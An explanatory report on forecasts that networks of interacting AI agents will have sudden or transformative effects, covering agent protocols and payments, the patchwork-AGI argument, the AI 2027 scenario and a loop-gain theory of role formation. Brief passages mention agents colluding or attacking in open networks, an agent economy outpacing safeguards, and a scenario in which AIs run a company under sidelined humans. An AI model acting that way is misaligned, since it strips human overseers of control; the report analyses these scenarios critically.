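# Forecasts of transformative emergent effects from interacting networks of AI agents

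## What exactly is being forecast, and how would we know it had happened?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a shell for running commands or a payment account. For example, an agent can find a flight, fill in the booking form and pay, while a chatbot can only suggest the flight. Developers increasingly connect agents to one another, and some researchers and commentators expect these connections to have large consequences. They think many agents working or trading together will do things that no single agent could, perhaps within a few years and perhaps with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

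In that loose form, the forecast can hardly turn out false, because almost any busy group of programs does something that one program did not do, and almost any economic change is large to somebody. The terms should therefore be defined before the evidence comes in. The easiest to define is "within a few years", which here means by the end of 2029.

### How agents reach tools, other agents and money

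A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that carries out requests in the text and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives these requests a common format, so a developer can write a connection to a calendar or a database once and use it with many models. The project's site, Model Context Protocol, compares it to a USB-C port. The announcement of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes an example in which the agent sends a few lines that name the action (call a tool), the tool (search) and the argument ("otters"). The maintainers also report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, which shows how many developers build on the standard but gives little indication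 of how much work agents do with it.

MCP connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card and hands over a task, and the two exchange messages and files until the task is done. A2A's documentation gives the example of a car repair shop. A customer's assistant agent reports a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent, which asks for a video and assigns a mechanic agent. The mechanic agent queries a diagnostic scanner over MCP, then asks a parts supplier's agent over A2A whether a part is in stock. The scanner returns one structured answer to each query, whereas the supplier's agent may ask questions or make a counter-offer, and its behaviour is harder to predict. More than 150 organisations back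 A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The built-in assistant on Huawei's phones already uses it to pass long tasks to agents inside apps, although the first stable version of A2A dates only from March 2026.

Payment is the newest layer. Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). x402, the payment rail that outsiders can inspect best, makes payment part of an ordinary web request. The buyer's software requests a resource, the server replies with a price, the software repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) traced about $52.7 million across 198.9 million such payments since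 May 2025, an average of about 26 cents each. Hodge then excluded addresses that paid themselves and other flows that did not look like commerce, which removed about half of the money. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or less than $2 million in about sixteen months even at the upper figure. The range is wide because a scheduled script and an agent leave identical records, and the stricter test probably misses agents that pay one service repeatedly.

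### Agent teams and open networks

The term "multi-agent system" covers both agent teams and open networks. In an agent team, one operator sets the goal, tools and communication channels, as when a software company has fifty agents work on one program. In an open network, agents with different owners and goals interact without a common operator. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a similar distinction between agents that form a group, like a fully automated firm, and agents that meet in a market, where prices combine what each participant knows.

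Evidence about a team of agents run by one operator may not carry over to a market of agents with different owners, or the reverse. A team's operator can run the same job with and without communication and compare the results, but nobody can rerun a market. Team members also share a goal, whereas agents in a network may have reasons to withhold information, collude or attack, and a safeguard that works inside one company does not control agents from outside it. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), noted that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with one another's. If a team gains nothing from discussion in an experiment, that does not show that a market would gain nothing, because traders who hold different information have more to tell one another than five copies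 of a model reading the same question.

The border is also porous. The repair shop's manager and mechanic form a team, but the parts supplier's agent belongs to somebody else.

### What makes an effect emergent

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) follows the usual definition of emergence, in which the parts of a system interact to produce behaviour at the level of the whole that nobody could deduce from the parts one by one. An ant colony is the standard example. This definition is too broad for a forecast, because the lowest grade of emergence in the typology the paper adopts includes the working of a mechanical watch. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent also depends on how clever the observer is, since the definition relies on what people can deduce.

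The rest of this report uses a stricter test. An effect is emergent if it depends on interaction and the same agents, with the same resources, would not produce it by working separately.

The words "with the same resources" matter most, because a group can do far better than one agent without any interaction. Suppose an agent repairs a certain kind of software fault in 30% of attempts, and an automatic test can identify a working repair. Five agents working independently will then succeed 83% of the time, since all five fail in only 17% of cases (0.7 to the fifth power).

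The same confusion occurs with real data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed experiments by Choi and colleagues on 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. A majority vote among five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', reached 74.7%. After two rounds of debate, the agents reached 71.5%. Debate therefore lowered accuracy on these tasks, even though it started from the same first answers and used more computation than the vote. Comparing it only with a single run would make it look beneficial.

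From cases like this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the rule that crediting a group with a gain requires comparing it with agents that do not communicate and that use at least as much of each resource declared in advance, such as text processed, money, time or tool calls. Ruling a gain out requires finding a non-communicating arrangement that uses no more of any of these resources and does at least as well. Any other comparison leaves the question open. Agents in a debate also have to read one another's answers, so the agents they are compared with need a larger text allowance. With five agents and two rounds, a debate uses the same amount of text as 10 + 20*r* separate answers, where *r* is the share of each answer's total text that the model writes (the rest is the prompt). If *r* is one half, a fair comparison is with twenty separate answers.

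Interaction can also make performance worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is named for the performance lost when two models must coordinate instead of acting alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, given the same reasoning budget, one agent generally matched or beat several on questions that require chaining facts.

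Some researchers use "emergence" to mean something else, a structure that a group has and no member has, and a group can have such a structure and still perform poorly. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the group learns only whether its total was too high or too low. If all the agents react alike, the total swings back and forth, so they need to take on different roles. Riedl tested for emergence by measuring whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the sum of what each member's guesses predict separately. Riedl found emergence in this sense but did not try to show that a team beats one agent, and in preliminary runs each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

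### What would count as transformative

A transformative effect is a change in the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. To make that measurable one has to pick numbers, and any choice is somewhat arbitrary. These three would be hard to reach by accident:

- World output, after inflation, grows by at least 10% in a calendar year. The norm of recent decades is roughly 3%. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, at 10% in about seven.
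- Output per hour worked in the United States rises by at least 8% a year for two years running, against a long-run norm of roughly 2%.
- Across the rich countries of the OECD, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job falls by ten percentage points within three years, without a fall in output.

The third measure is included because a society could change profoundly while growth stayed ordinary. All three measures lag and capture free services badly, and statistical offices revise them for years. Tomašev and colleagues point to a further delay, the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a new general technology first spend heavily on reorganisation, which lowers measured productivity before any gain shows. A transformation that began in 2028 might not be visible in the figures for 2029.

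### Three claims that often travel together

Forecasts about agent networks usually combine three claims: that groups gain new capabilities, that the gain comes suddenly, and that it transforms society. Each can be true without the others. According to the SIPRI essay, escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a fifteen-minute collapse of the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash was sudden and came from interaction, but it gave nobody a new capability and didn't change how the economy produces things. Electricity transformed society, but gradually, over decades. And a team of agents may learn to write better financial reports with no noticeable effect outside the finance department.

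The distinction matters for probabilities because a forecast of all three cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Tomašev and colleagues allow that skills could accumulate gradually, that better software for distributing tasks could cause a sudden jump, and that there may be no identifiable moment of arrival. In their account, the timing depends on how cheap it becomes to replace human labour with agents.

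### How to recognise a generally capable network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *patchwork AGI* for a network of agents that has this general capability when no single member does. They propose to recognise it by whether the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. As a structural indicator, they suggest monitoring communication between agents for stable, densely connected sub-networks that act as persistent "intelligence cores".

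The first criterion is hard to apply even to the paper's own example. One agent coordinates a financial analysis, a second searches for filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code on them. None could produce the report alone, but mostly because each lacks a tool or a document, and a single agent with all the tools might manage it. A serious test has to give each agent everything the group has, including its budget, and even then a failure shows only that nobody found the right instructions. Human helpers make the result even harder to interpret. Tomašev and colleagues accept a network that hires people for narrow tasks as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", provided the agents set the objectives.

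Breadth is even harder to judge, because the paper doesn't specify how many domains a network must cover or how well it must perform in them. The comparison with single models also changes as those models improve. A task that only a coalition could do in January may be within one member's ability by summer, so a network could stop qualifying as patchwork AGI without getting any worse.

To detect the dense sub-networks, an observer needs the interaction graph, most of which sits in private logs. It is also unclear what counts as a node, because agents can be copies of one another, start sub-agents, or disappear and return under the same name, a difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A dense network is not necessarily an intelligent one. Hodge found that x402 commerce in the first half of 2026 was heavily concentrated in a single payment contract, which would look like a core on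 a graph but was billing software.

### Three questions that could come out false

A forecast becomes testable once it has a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it came true. The three questions below cover capability in teams, suddenness in open networks, and transformation. Their thresholds are illustrative.

1. *By 31 December 2029, will an agent team solve at least half of a set of tasks of which the same agents, working separately, solve less than a tenth?* The answer is yes if a published test covers at least 100 tasks in five fields named beforehand, gives the separate agents every tool and document and at least as much text, money and tool use as the team, and a second research group reproduces the result. A task counts as solved separately if any one of the separate attempts succeeds. In shorthand, team@k (the result of *k* agents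 that communicate) must reach 50% where best@k (the best result of *k* agents that do not) stays below 10%. This is deliberately severe. A team could be commercially valuable and fall well short of it.

2. *By 31 December 2029, will agents' payments over x402 exceed $10 million in some month, having been at least a hundred times smaller a year earlier?* The answer is yes if TRM Labs or a comparable firm finds this using Hodge's strict test, which keeps only payers with small, varying payments over several months who have either registered as agents or paid more than one seller. The starting point is $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Since the test requires payments that average less than a dollar, the threshold implies more than ten million payments a month. The weakness is that traffic is only a proxy for ability, and that it could move to card networks, where outsiders cannot count it.

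3. *Will world output grow by at least 10% in any calendar year from 2027 to 2029?* The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2030 decides. A "no" would count against the strongest forecasts, subject to the lag in the statistics. A "yes" would leave the cause open, because one very capable model, running as millions of copies that never communicate, might have the same effect on output. To credit the network, one would also need evidence of the kind the first question demands.

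## Who expects transformative effects from agent networks, and why?

Researchers who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about whether networks of agents matter more than copies of a single very capable model. Those who emphasize networks have mostly argued about what form advanced AI will take, without giving dates or probabilities. The best-known scenario built around a single strong model includes dates, and its authors attach probabilities to them. In November 2026 they moved their forecast dates much closer.

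### Services, collectives and modules

The idea that general intelligence could belong to many systems together is older than today's agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which AI develops as a growing set of services, each limited to a specific task. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Drexler held that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating such services than from one all-purpose agent. This claim does not imply when either would happen.

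Drexler's services are specialists, whereas the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered a group of generalists. If a developer trains one AI that can do any human job, the developer will want to copy it many times to get more work done, and copies doing research will achieve more by sharing their findings. Ngo called the result a collective AGI. He based the idea on human history, in which millions of people came to dominate chimpanzees by accumulating culture, though no one person was clever enough to do so alone. Ngo thought it reasonably likely that developers would train AGI among other agents, but gave no probability or date.

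Ngo also conceded that the parts of a single large system probably work together more efficiently than separate agents do, because training fits them to one another. He thought a person with a brain twice the usual size would probably outthink two ordinary people working together. But a collective has the advantage that it can reorganise itself, which is much easier than redesigning a brain.

A more practical argument comes from software engineering. Large programs consist of separate parts because parts are easier to write, test and replace, and a specialised part often beats a general one. Early versions of ChatGPT regularly made illegal chess moves, yet a program that passed the position to the chess engine Stockfish would have beaten every human player. A general AI might therefore consist of a manager that hands each job to an expert system. But Stockfish is a tool, and a language model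 that uses a tool is still one agent. The argument for a network also needs a reason why the expert parts should be agents.

### The patchwork argument

Tomašev and colleagues have made the most complete case that AGI could arrive as a network. Their argument for patchwork AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. The skills of AI models are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, and no single model convincingly covers everything that humans can do.
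2. Agents differ even more than models, because developers give them different tools and different scaffolding (the program around a model that structures its work). Scaffolding for one field builds in knowledge of that field, often at some cost elsewhere, so agents become specialists.
3. Buyers want cheap specialists. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often settle for one that is good enough. Even if the strongest models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less.
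4. A network can route each task to the agent with the best skill or tool for it, and can split up a task that no agent can do whole. This gets round the limits of any one agent, such as how much text it can take in at once.
5. Agents have advantages over people in coordinating. They exchange information very quickly, copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, and a coordinator can deal with every member directly, which removes layers of management.
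6. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find one another and combine their skills.

They conclude that AGI may first appear as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work. This economy might not need a central coordinator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly. A short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Séb Krier, continued*, called the paper "some of the most important work of our time" but added no argument.

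The economic steps are the most convincing, but they explain why a network would be cheap better than why it would be capable. Routing easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model lowers costs, but the system still cannot answer any question that the expensive model could not. A network gains a new capability only if its agents do different parts of a task that none of them could complete alone.

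Some invented numbers show when that works. Suppose a job has four steps, each of which can fail independently, and the job fails if any step does. A generalist that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 24% of jobs. Four specialists, each 95% reliable at its own step, complete 81%. But if the generalist improves to 93% per step, and each of the three handovers between specialists fails 5% of the time, the generalist completes 75% of jobs and the specialists 70%. Specialists improve too, but at 95% they have less room to. The patchwork therefore does better only if using specialists for the generalist's weak spots prevents more failures than the handovers add.

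Tomašev and colleagues support their claim that AI models' skills are uneven partly with measurements from 2025, when most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than about three hours. That figure is now well out of date, and the models' weak spots have been shrinking. This does not refute the argument, since skills can all improve and remain uneven, but a generalist now needs help with fewer ordinary tasks.

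The reasons for expecting networks to work well are also in tension, because the differences that let agents complement one another make it harder for them to coordinate. Copies of one model share its aims, but they also share its blind spots, even when they are given different job titles. A network of agents from many developers would have a wider range of skills but also more varied interests. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both tightly aligned groups and competitive markets, and leave open which suits which situation.

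### Hyper-adoption, and a timeline that is not in the paper

In the patchwork account, when general intelligence emerges depends on the cost of connecting agents to firms' systems. If that cost stays high, few agents interact, and general intelligence arrives later or not at all. If common standards bring it close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues think "hyper-adoption" could follow, with the agent economy becoming complex too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

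So far, agent standards have spread much faster than agent commerce. Developers download MCP's software kits in enormous numbers, while identifiable payments by agents over x402 are still tiny. This is weak evidence because x402 is only one payment protocol, and a new one, but it suggests that a common message format removes only some of the obstacles to such commerce. A firm also has to decide whether to trust a stranger's agent with its data and who pays when something goes wrong.

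Tomašev and colleagues call the emergence of AGI from groups of agents "highly plausible", but they give no dates or probabilities. They want developers to prepare for it, which can be worthwhile even if the odds are modest. They worry most about an unplanned patchwork of agents, because it might become generally capable without anyone recognising it, whereas a company that sets out to build AGI from modules can include safeguards from the start. They also mention a rapid transition to superintelligence, in which a network improves its own members and structure. This is the closest the paper comes to forecasting sudden transformation, though they present it as a risk to guard against.

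Kumar, in *DeepMind*, an article on the website of Arahi AI, which sells software for building agents, attributes a timeline to the Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues that the paper does not contain. Kumar lists "timeline predictions" among the paper's key points: networks of 5 to 10 agents by 2025–2026, 50 to 100 by 2028, and more than 1,000 by 2030, with "potential emergent AGI behaviors". The paper's current version, which cites research from 2026, gives no dates for networks of any size, so these dates are attributable to the vendor's article and not to Google DeepMind. Kumar also reports that AGI "won't be" a single system, whereas Tomašev and colleagues write that it may first emerge as a patchwork, and credits agent networks with "exponential capability growth", which the paper does not support.

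### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

Tomašev and colleagues reason mainly from economics. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reason from history and reach a bolder conclusion. An "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. They also apply the term to earlier leaps in intelligence, and argue that each came from a new kind of social unit rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their economic function, so the system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe.

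Their second premise concerns current AI. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, with other researchers, studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' intermediate text resembled a conversation between people with different perspectives who raise questions, check claims and settle disagreements. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, they found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems, which longer thinking alone did not explain. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and other models rewarded only for accuracy also became more conversational.

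Agents can also split into copies, give the copies different parts of a problem and recombine the results, and each copy can do the same. Evans and colleagues conclude that, if intelligence has always grown through social organisation, the next intelligence explosion will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They expect it to resemble the growth of a city. They call the familiar picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". Although they are confident about the form of the explosion, they give no date for it and no probability that it will happen.

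History is a poor guide to how quickly agent networks might have transformative effects. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, but most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century. Language took far longer to develop, and primate brains evolved over millions of years. Evans and colleagues do not discuss how long these transitions took. Agents could move faster because software can be copied in seconds and the copies do not have to grow up, but the historical cases do not strengthen that argument. Evans and colleagues also argue that large populations of agents will need their own equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies, which people have generally been slow to build.

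The cases are also less purely social than the argument needs. The research on primates links larger groups to larger brains, so the individuals changed for the better along with the group. Chimpanzees live in groups too, but they have not developed writing. Human culture seems to have required individuals who were already unusually good at learning from one another. If the same holds for AI, better models come first and better societies of models follow, which is close to what the other side believes. The list of cases also leaves out the groups that grew larger without becoming cleverer.

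The evidence from reasoning models can support either side. If debate makes a model more accurate and the model can debate itself, it has less need of other agents. An internal debate also does not count as interaction between agents under the test of emergence set out earlier.

Evans and colleagues conclude that "in a very real sense" the intelligence explosion is "already here". They see it in every reasoning model, in work that people and AI do together, in agents that copy themselves, and in the constitutional questions society must now begin to ask. All four exist today and would exist whether or not a transformation followed. World output could grow by 3% a year until 2040 without contradicting the claim. Their claim that the explosion will be plural is nearly as hard to disprove, because a single dominant model with an internal debate would still count as a society. Their essay is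 better read as advice on designing institutions for agents than as a forecast.

### One strong model and its copies

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. They predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. In their scenario, AI that does AI research drives this change.

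In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027. Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Each human researcher manages a team of AIs. By March, thousands of automated researchers have helped find two major improvements, one in how the model thinks and one in how it learns from hard problems. These produce Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast as normal.

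Multiplying these figures gives the labour of 1.5 million top coders, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks and to the diminishing value of additional coding. About half of past AI progress has come from more computing power, which faster algorithmic work does not supply. They therefore estimate that the overall pace roughly doubles.

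The number of copies therefore matters less than it first appears. The scenario depends on a loop in which automated researchers find better methods, the methods produce a better model, and the company can then replace every copy with that model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes this loop as leading from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. A network of specialists has no equivalent shortcut, because improving one member does not automatically improve the others.

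The copies do interact, since OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that it must solve together with a thousand other copies. According to an online summary of *AI 2027*, the company later becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans. The scenario therefore closely resembles Ngo's collective AGI. It describes a very large team of agents with one operator, and it does not require a market or agents with different owners. Both this scenario and the patchwork argument involve many interacting agents, but they disagree about whether the decisive gains come from better models or from connecting models that already exist.

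### Current timelines

*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of anything faster.

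Since then the forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

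An August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project shows how such a date is calculated. Its simplest method extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and assumed that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date in spring 2028. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. The main data for the doubling time were surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

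By November the group thought these dates were too late. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

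Lifland and colleagues make a more specific forecast than Tomašev and colleagues or Evans and colleagues, and to their credit, it could be proved wrong within the next thirteen months. Their numbers should be treated with some caution, however. They assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, and they depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of this size by November. Either something surprising happened or the model was poor, and the possibility that it was poor is a reason to be less sure of the revised dates too. The group's simpler extrapolations still range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

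The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do. If an AI became able to automate all office work in December 2027, it would not yet have done so, and world output for the year might look quite ordinary.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

Both sides expect enormous numbers of agents and rapid progress, so neither prediction helps decide between them. A more useful test would compare communicating agents with agents that cannot communicate, giving both groups the same model and budget. If communication adds little, the agents' performance comes from the model. If it adds a lot, and adds more as the number of agents grows, the result supports the patchwork argument.

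A comparison over time would be even more informative. Researchers could take the hardest tasks that a team of today's agents can do but a single agent cannot, and give them to a single agent running the next model, with the same tools and budget as the team. If the single agent regularly catches up within a few months, networks provide a temporary lead over the next model. That lead could be very valuable commercially, but it would not make networks the main route to AGI. If the gap persists over several generations of models, organisation contributes something that better models do not replace.

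If the patchwork account is right, a mixture of specialists should beat the same number of copies of the best available model at equal cost, because the specialists' skills complement one another. If the copies do just as well, complementary skills are not the source of the gain, although Ngo's account of a collective could still be right. Researchers can also replace a group's strongest member with a weaker model. If the group's performance falls to about that of its next-best member, the strongest member was responsible for most of the group's success.

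The order of events outside the laboratory offers a cruder test. Hyper-adoption implies that networks' abilities should jump after the cost of connecting agents falls, even if models have not improved much. If jumps instead keep following the release of stronger models, and cheaper integration alone leads to little, the single-model view looks better. Prices and usage would also show whether buyers move to cheap specialists or keep paying for the strongest general model.

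The views are hardest to tell apart inside the leading AI companies, where much of the relevant work happens. METR's estimate covers Anthropic's overall pace, so it does not separate the acceleration due to agents sharing findings from that due to better agents working alone. A company could measure the effect of sharing by randomly assigning similar research projects to agents that can read one another's results and agents that cannot, with the same model and computing budget for both groups.

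## How could interaction produce a sudden change?

Protocols improve and connections get cheaper gradually, so agent networks can only have sudden effects if a small change in the connections causes a large change in what the agents do together. The usual explanation is feedback, in which each agent responds to what the others are doing and they respond to it in turn.

### A simple threshold

Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between two equally good options, and 600 prefer A. One at a time, agents look at the split and choose again. If an agent facing a 60–40 split chooses A 55% of the time, the majority shrinks. A smaller majority attracts fewer agents, so the group drifts back to an even split. If the agent instead chooses A 65% of the time, the majority grows and attracts more agents until it levels off.

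The gain is the new lead over an even split divided by the old one. An agent that responds to a ten-point lead with a five-point lead has a gain of 0.5, and one that responds with a fifteen-point lead has a gain of 1.5. Raising the gain from 0.95 to 1.05 hardly changes an individual agent, which now responds to a ten-point lead by choosing A 60.5% of the time instead of 59.5%. But the group now settles on a lasting majority, where before it always returned to an even split. A gain of one is a coordination threshold, the point at which feedback between agents becomes strong enough for stable roles or conventions to sustain themselves.

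A group also becomes more sensitive as it approaches the threshold. Feedback multiplies the effect of a steady outside push by 1/(1 − gain), which is 2 at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. In principle, an observer could use this growing sensitivity as a warning.

### A game that rewards different roles

Following the majority makes agents alike, but a division of labour needs them to differ. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) worked out when feedback can produce lasting differences between agents. The paper presents a mathematical theory with numerical simulations of simple agents, but no experiments on language models.

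It starts from a game in which two agents meet and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, they get in each other's way and lose 1 each. If both defer, they get 3 each. If one goes and the other defers, the first gets 6 and the second gets 2, an average of 4. Puelma Touzel suggests that agents sharing a task queue or a codebase face similar payoffs, because two agents doing the same thing interfere with each other, while a coder and a reviewer do not.

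Without a way to tell who should go, the agents cannot reliably reach the average of 4. If both defer, each gets 3, but either could get 6 by going instead, so mutual deferring is unstable. The stable arrangement that treats both alike is for each to go at random half the time. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and each agent averages (−1 + 6 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5. Complementary roles can therefore raise each agent's average by up to 1.5 per meeting.

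The theory concerns agents that have to find their roles without an operator assigning them. Each agent has a persistent identity, which is a running summary of how it has acted in each kind of task. This identity fades over time, and random influences disturb it. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their identities. Based on that reading, an agent goes if it appears to rank higher and defers if it appears to rank lower. Each action updates the agent's identity, so an agent that goes will rank a little higher next time.

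At first the agents differ only by chance. An agent that ranks slightly above the others goes slightly more than half the time, which raises its rank further. Meanwhile, its identity keeps fading towards the average. Roles form if this reinforcement is stronger than the fading.

### The loop gain

Puelma Touzel combines these influences into one number, the loop gain Λ. For a single kind of task it is:

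Λ = (2β/γ) × η × (1 − ρ)/σ × *u*

- **Identity persistence, 2β/γ.** β measures how strongly an agent's actions change its identity per unit of time, and γ how quickly the identity fades. Agents with longer memories have a higher loop gain.
- **Cognitive capacity, η.** This measures how well an agent turns noisy readings into the right choice. For an agent that averages *T* readings, η = √(*T*/2π), which is about 0.40 for one reading and twice that for four.
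- **Channel fidelity, (1 − ρ)/σ.** σ is the noise in each reading, and ρ is the correlation between the ranks of the agents that meet. Random pairing gives ρ = 0. If the platform always pairs high-ranking agents with low-ranking ones, ρ approaches −1 and the gain doubles. If it pairs like with like, ρ approaches 1 and there is no difference left to read.
- **Strength of the schema, *u*.** A schema is a shared rule about which past behaviour matters in a given kind of task, for example that whichever agent has usually written the code should write it again. With several overlapping schemas, the single number *u* becomes a matrix, and its eigenvalues take the place of the individual strengths.

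Near the starting point, an agent's distance from the average, *x*, changes at the rate −γ(1 − Λ)*x*, apart from noise. The threshold is at Λ = 1 because the rate changes sign there. If Λ is below one, the rate has the opposite sign to *x*, so any difference shrinks. Above one, the difference grows until a restoring force that increases with distance stops it, and the population separates into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer.

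Suppose, with invented values, that β = γ, σ = 1 and *u* = 1, with random pairing and one reading per meeting. The loop gain is then 2 × 0.40, or about 0.80, and no roles form. If the platform reduces the noise by a quarter, the gain rises to 1.06 and roles appear, even though the agents have not changed.

Better connections can make up for weakness in the agents only up to a point. When *u* = 1, η must exceed σγ/4β for roles to last, even with the best possible pairing. Below that level, agents misread one another too often for the feedback to work.

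### Gradual cascades and avalanches

A real platform would host many kinds of tasks, each with its own schema. The first three factors in the loop gain are the same for every schema, so a schema crosses the threshold when the product of those factors exceeds 1/*u*. The order and spacing of the crossings therefore depend on how the schemas' strengths compare.

If four schemas have strengths of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, they cross the threshold when the shared part of the gain reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each doubling adds one new division of labour, and an observer who had watched the first three could predict the fourth. If fifty schemas have the same strength, they cross together, which Puelma Touzel calls an avalanche. An observer couldn't predict it from the number of existing roles, because there are none beforehand.

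Between these extremes, the pace can be misleading. With one strong schema and many weak ones, a single role appears early, followed by a long quiet period when the process looks finished, and then all the other roles appear together. A set of schemas with no particular structure produces roles slowly at first and then in a burst.

In the theory, schemas can also grow stronger by bringing their users more income, but they all share a communication channel with limited capacity. If the channel has room for every schema, they all reach the same maximum strength, and equal strengths are the condition for an avalanche. If there isn't room for even one at full strength, a single schema takes almost all the capacity. Puelma Touzel conjectures that maturing platforms might move towards the settings where new roles arrive in clusters, but the model holds these settings fixed, so it does not derive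 this change.

### Measuring the gain before roles appear

Systems near a threshold usually recover from disturbances more slowly, and researchers in other fields use this slowing as a warning. Here the recovery time is 1/(γ(1 − Λ)), which grows without limit as Λ approaches one. But measuring it requires a long record, so if a company upgrades its platform quickly, the population may cross the threshold before anyone can detect the slowing.

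Puelma Touzel therefore proposes a measurement that needs only a snapshot of many agents. Below the threshold, random disturbances spread the agents' identities out a little, and feedback widens the spread. Along each dimension, the variance equals the variance without feedback divided by (1 − Λ), so the gain Λ is 0.5 if feedback doubles the variance and 0.9 if feedback increases it tenfold. Repeating this for every dimension gives the gains of all the schemas, including those far from the threshold, and these gains indicate whether a gradual cascade or an avalanche is coming.

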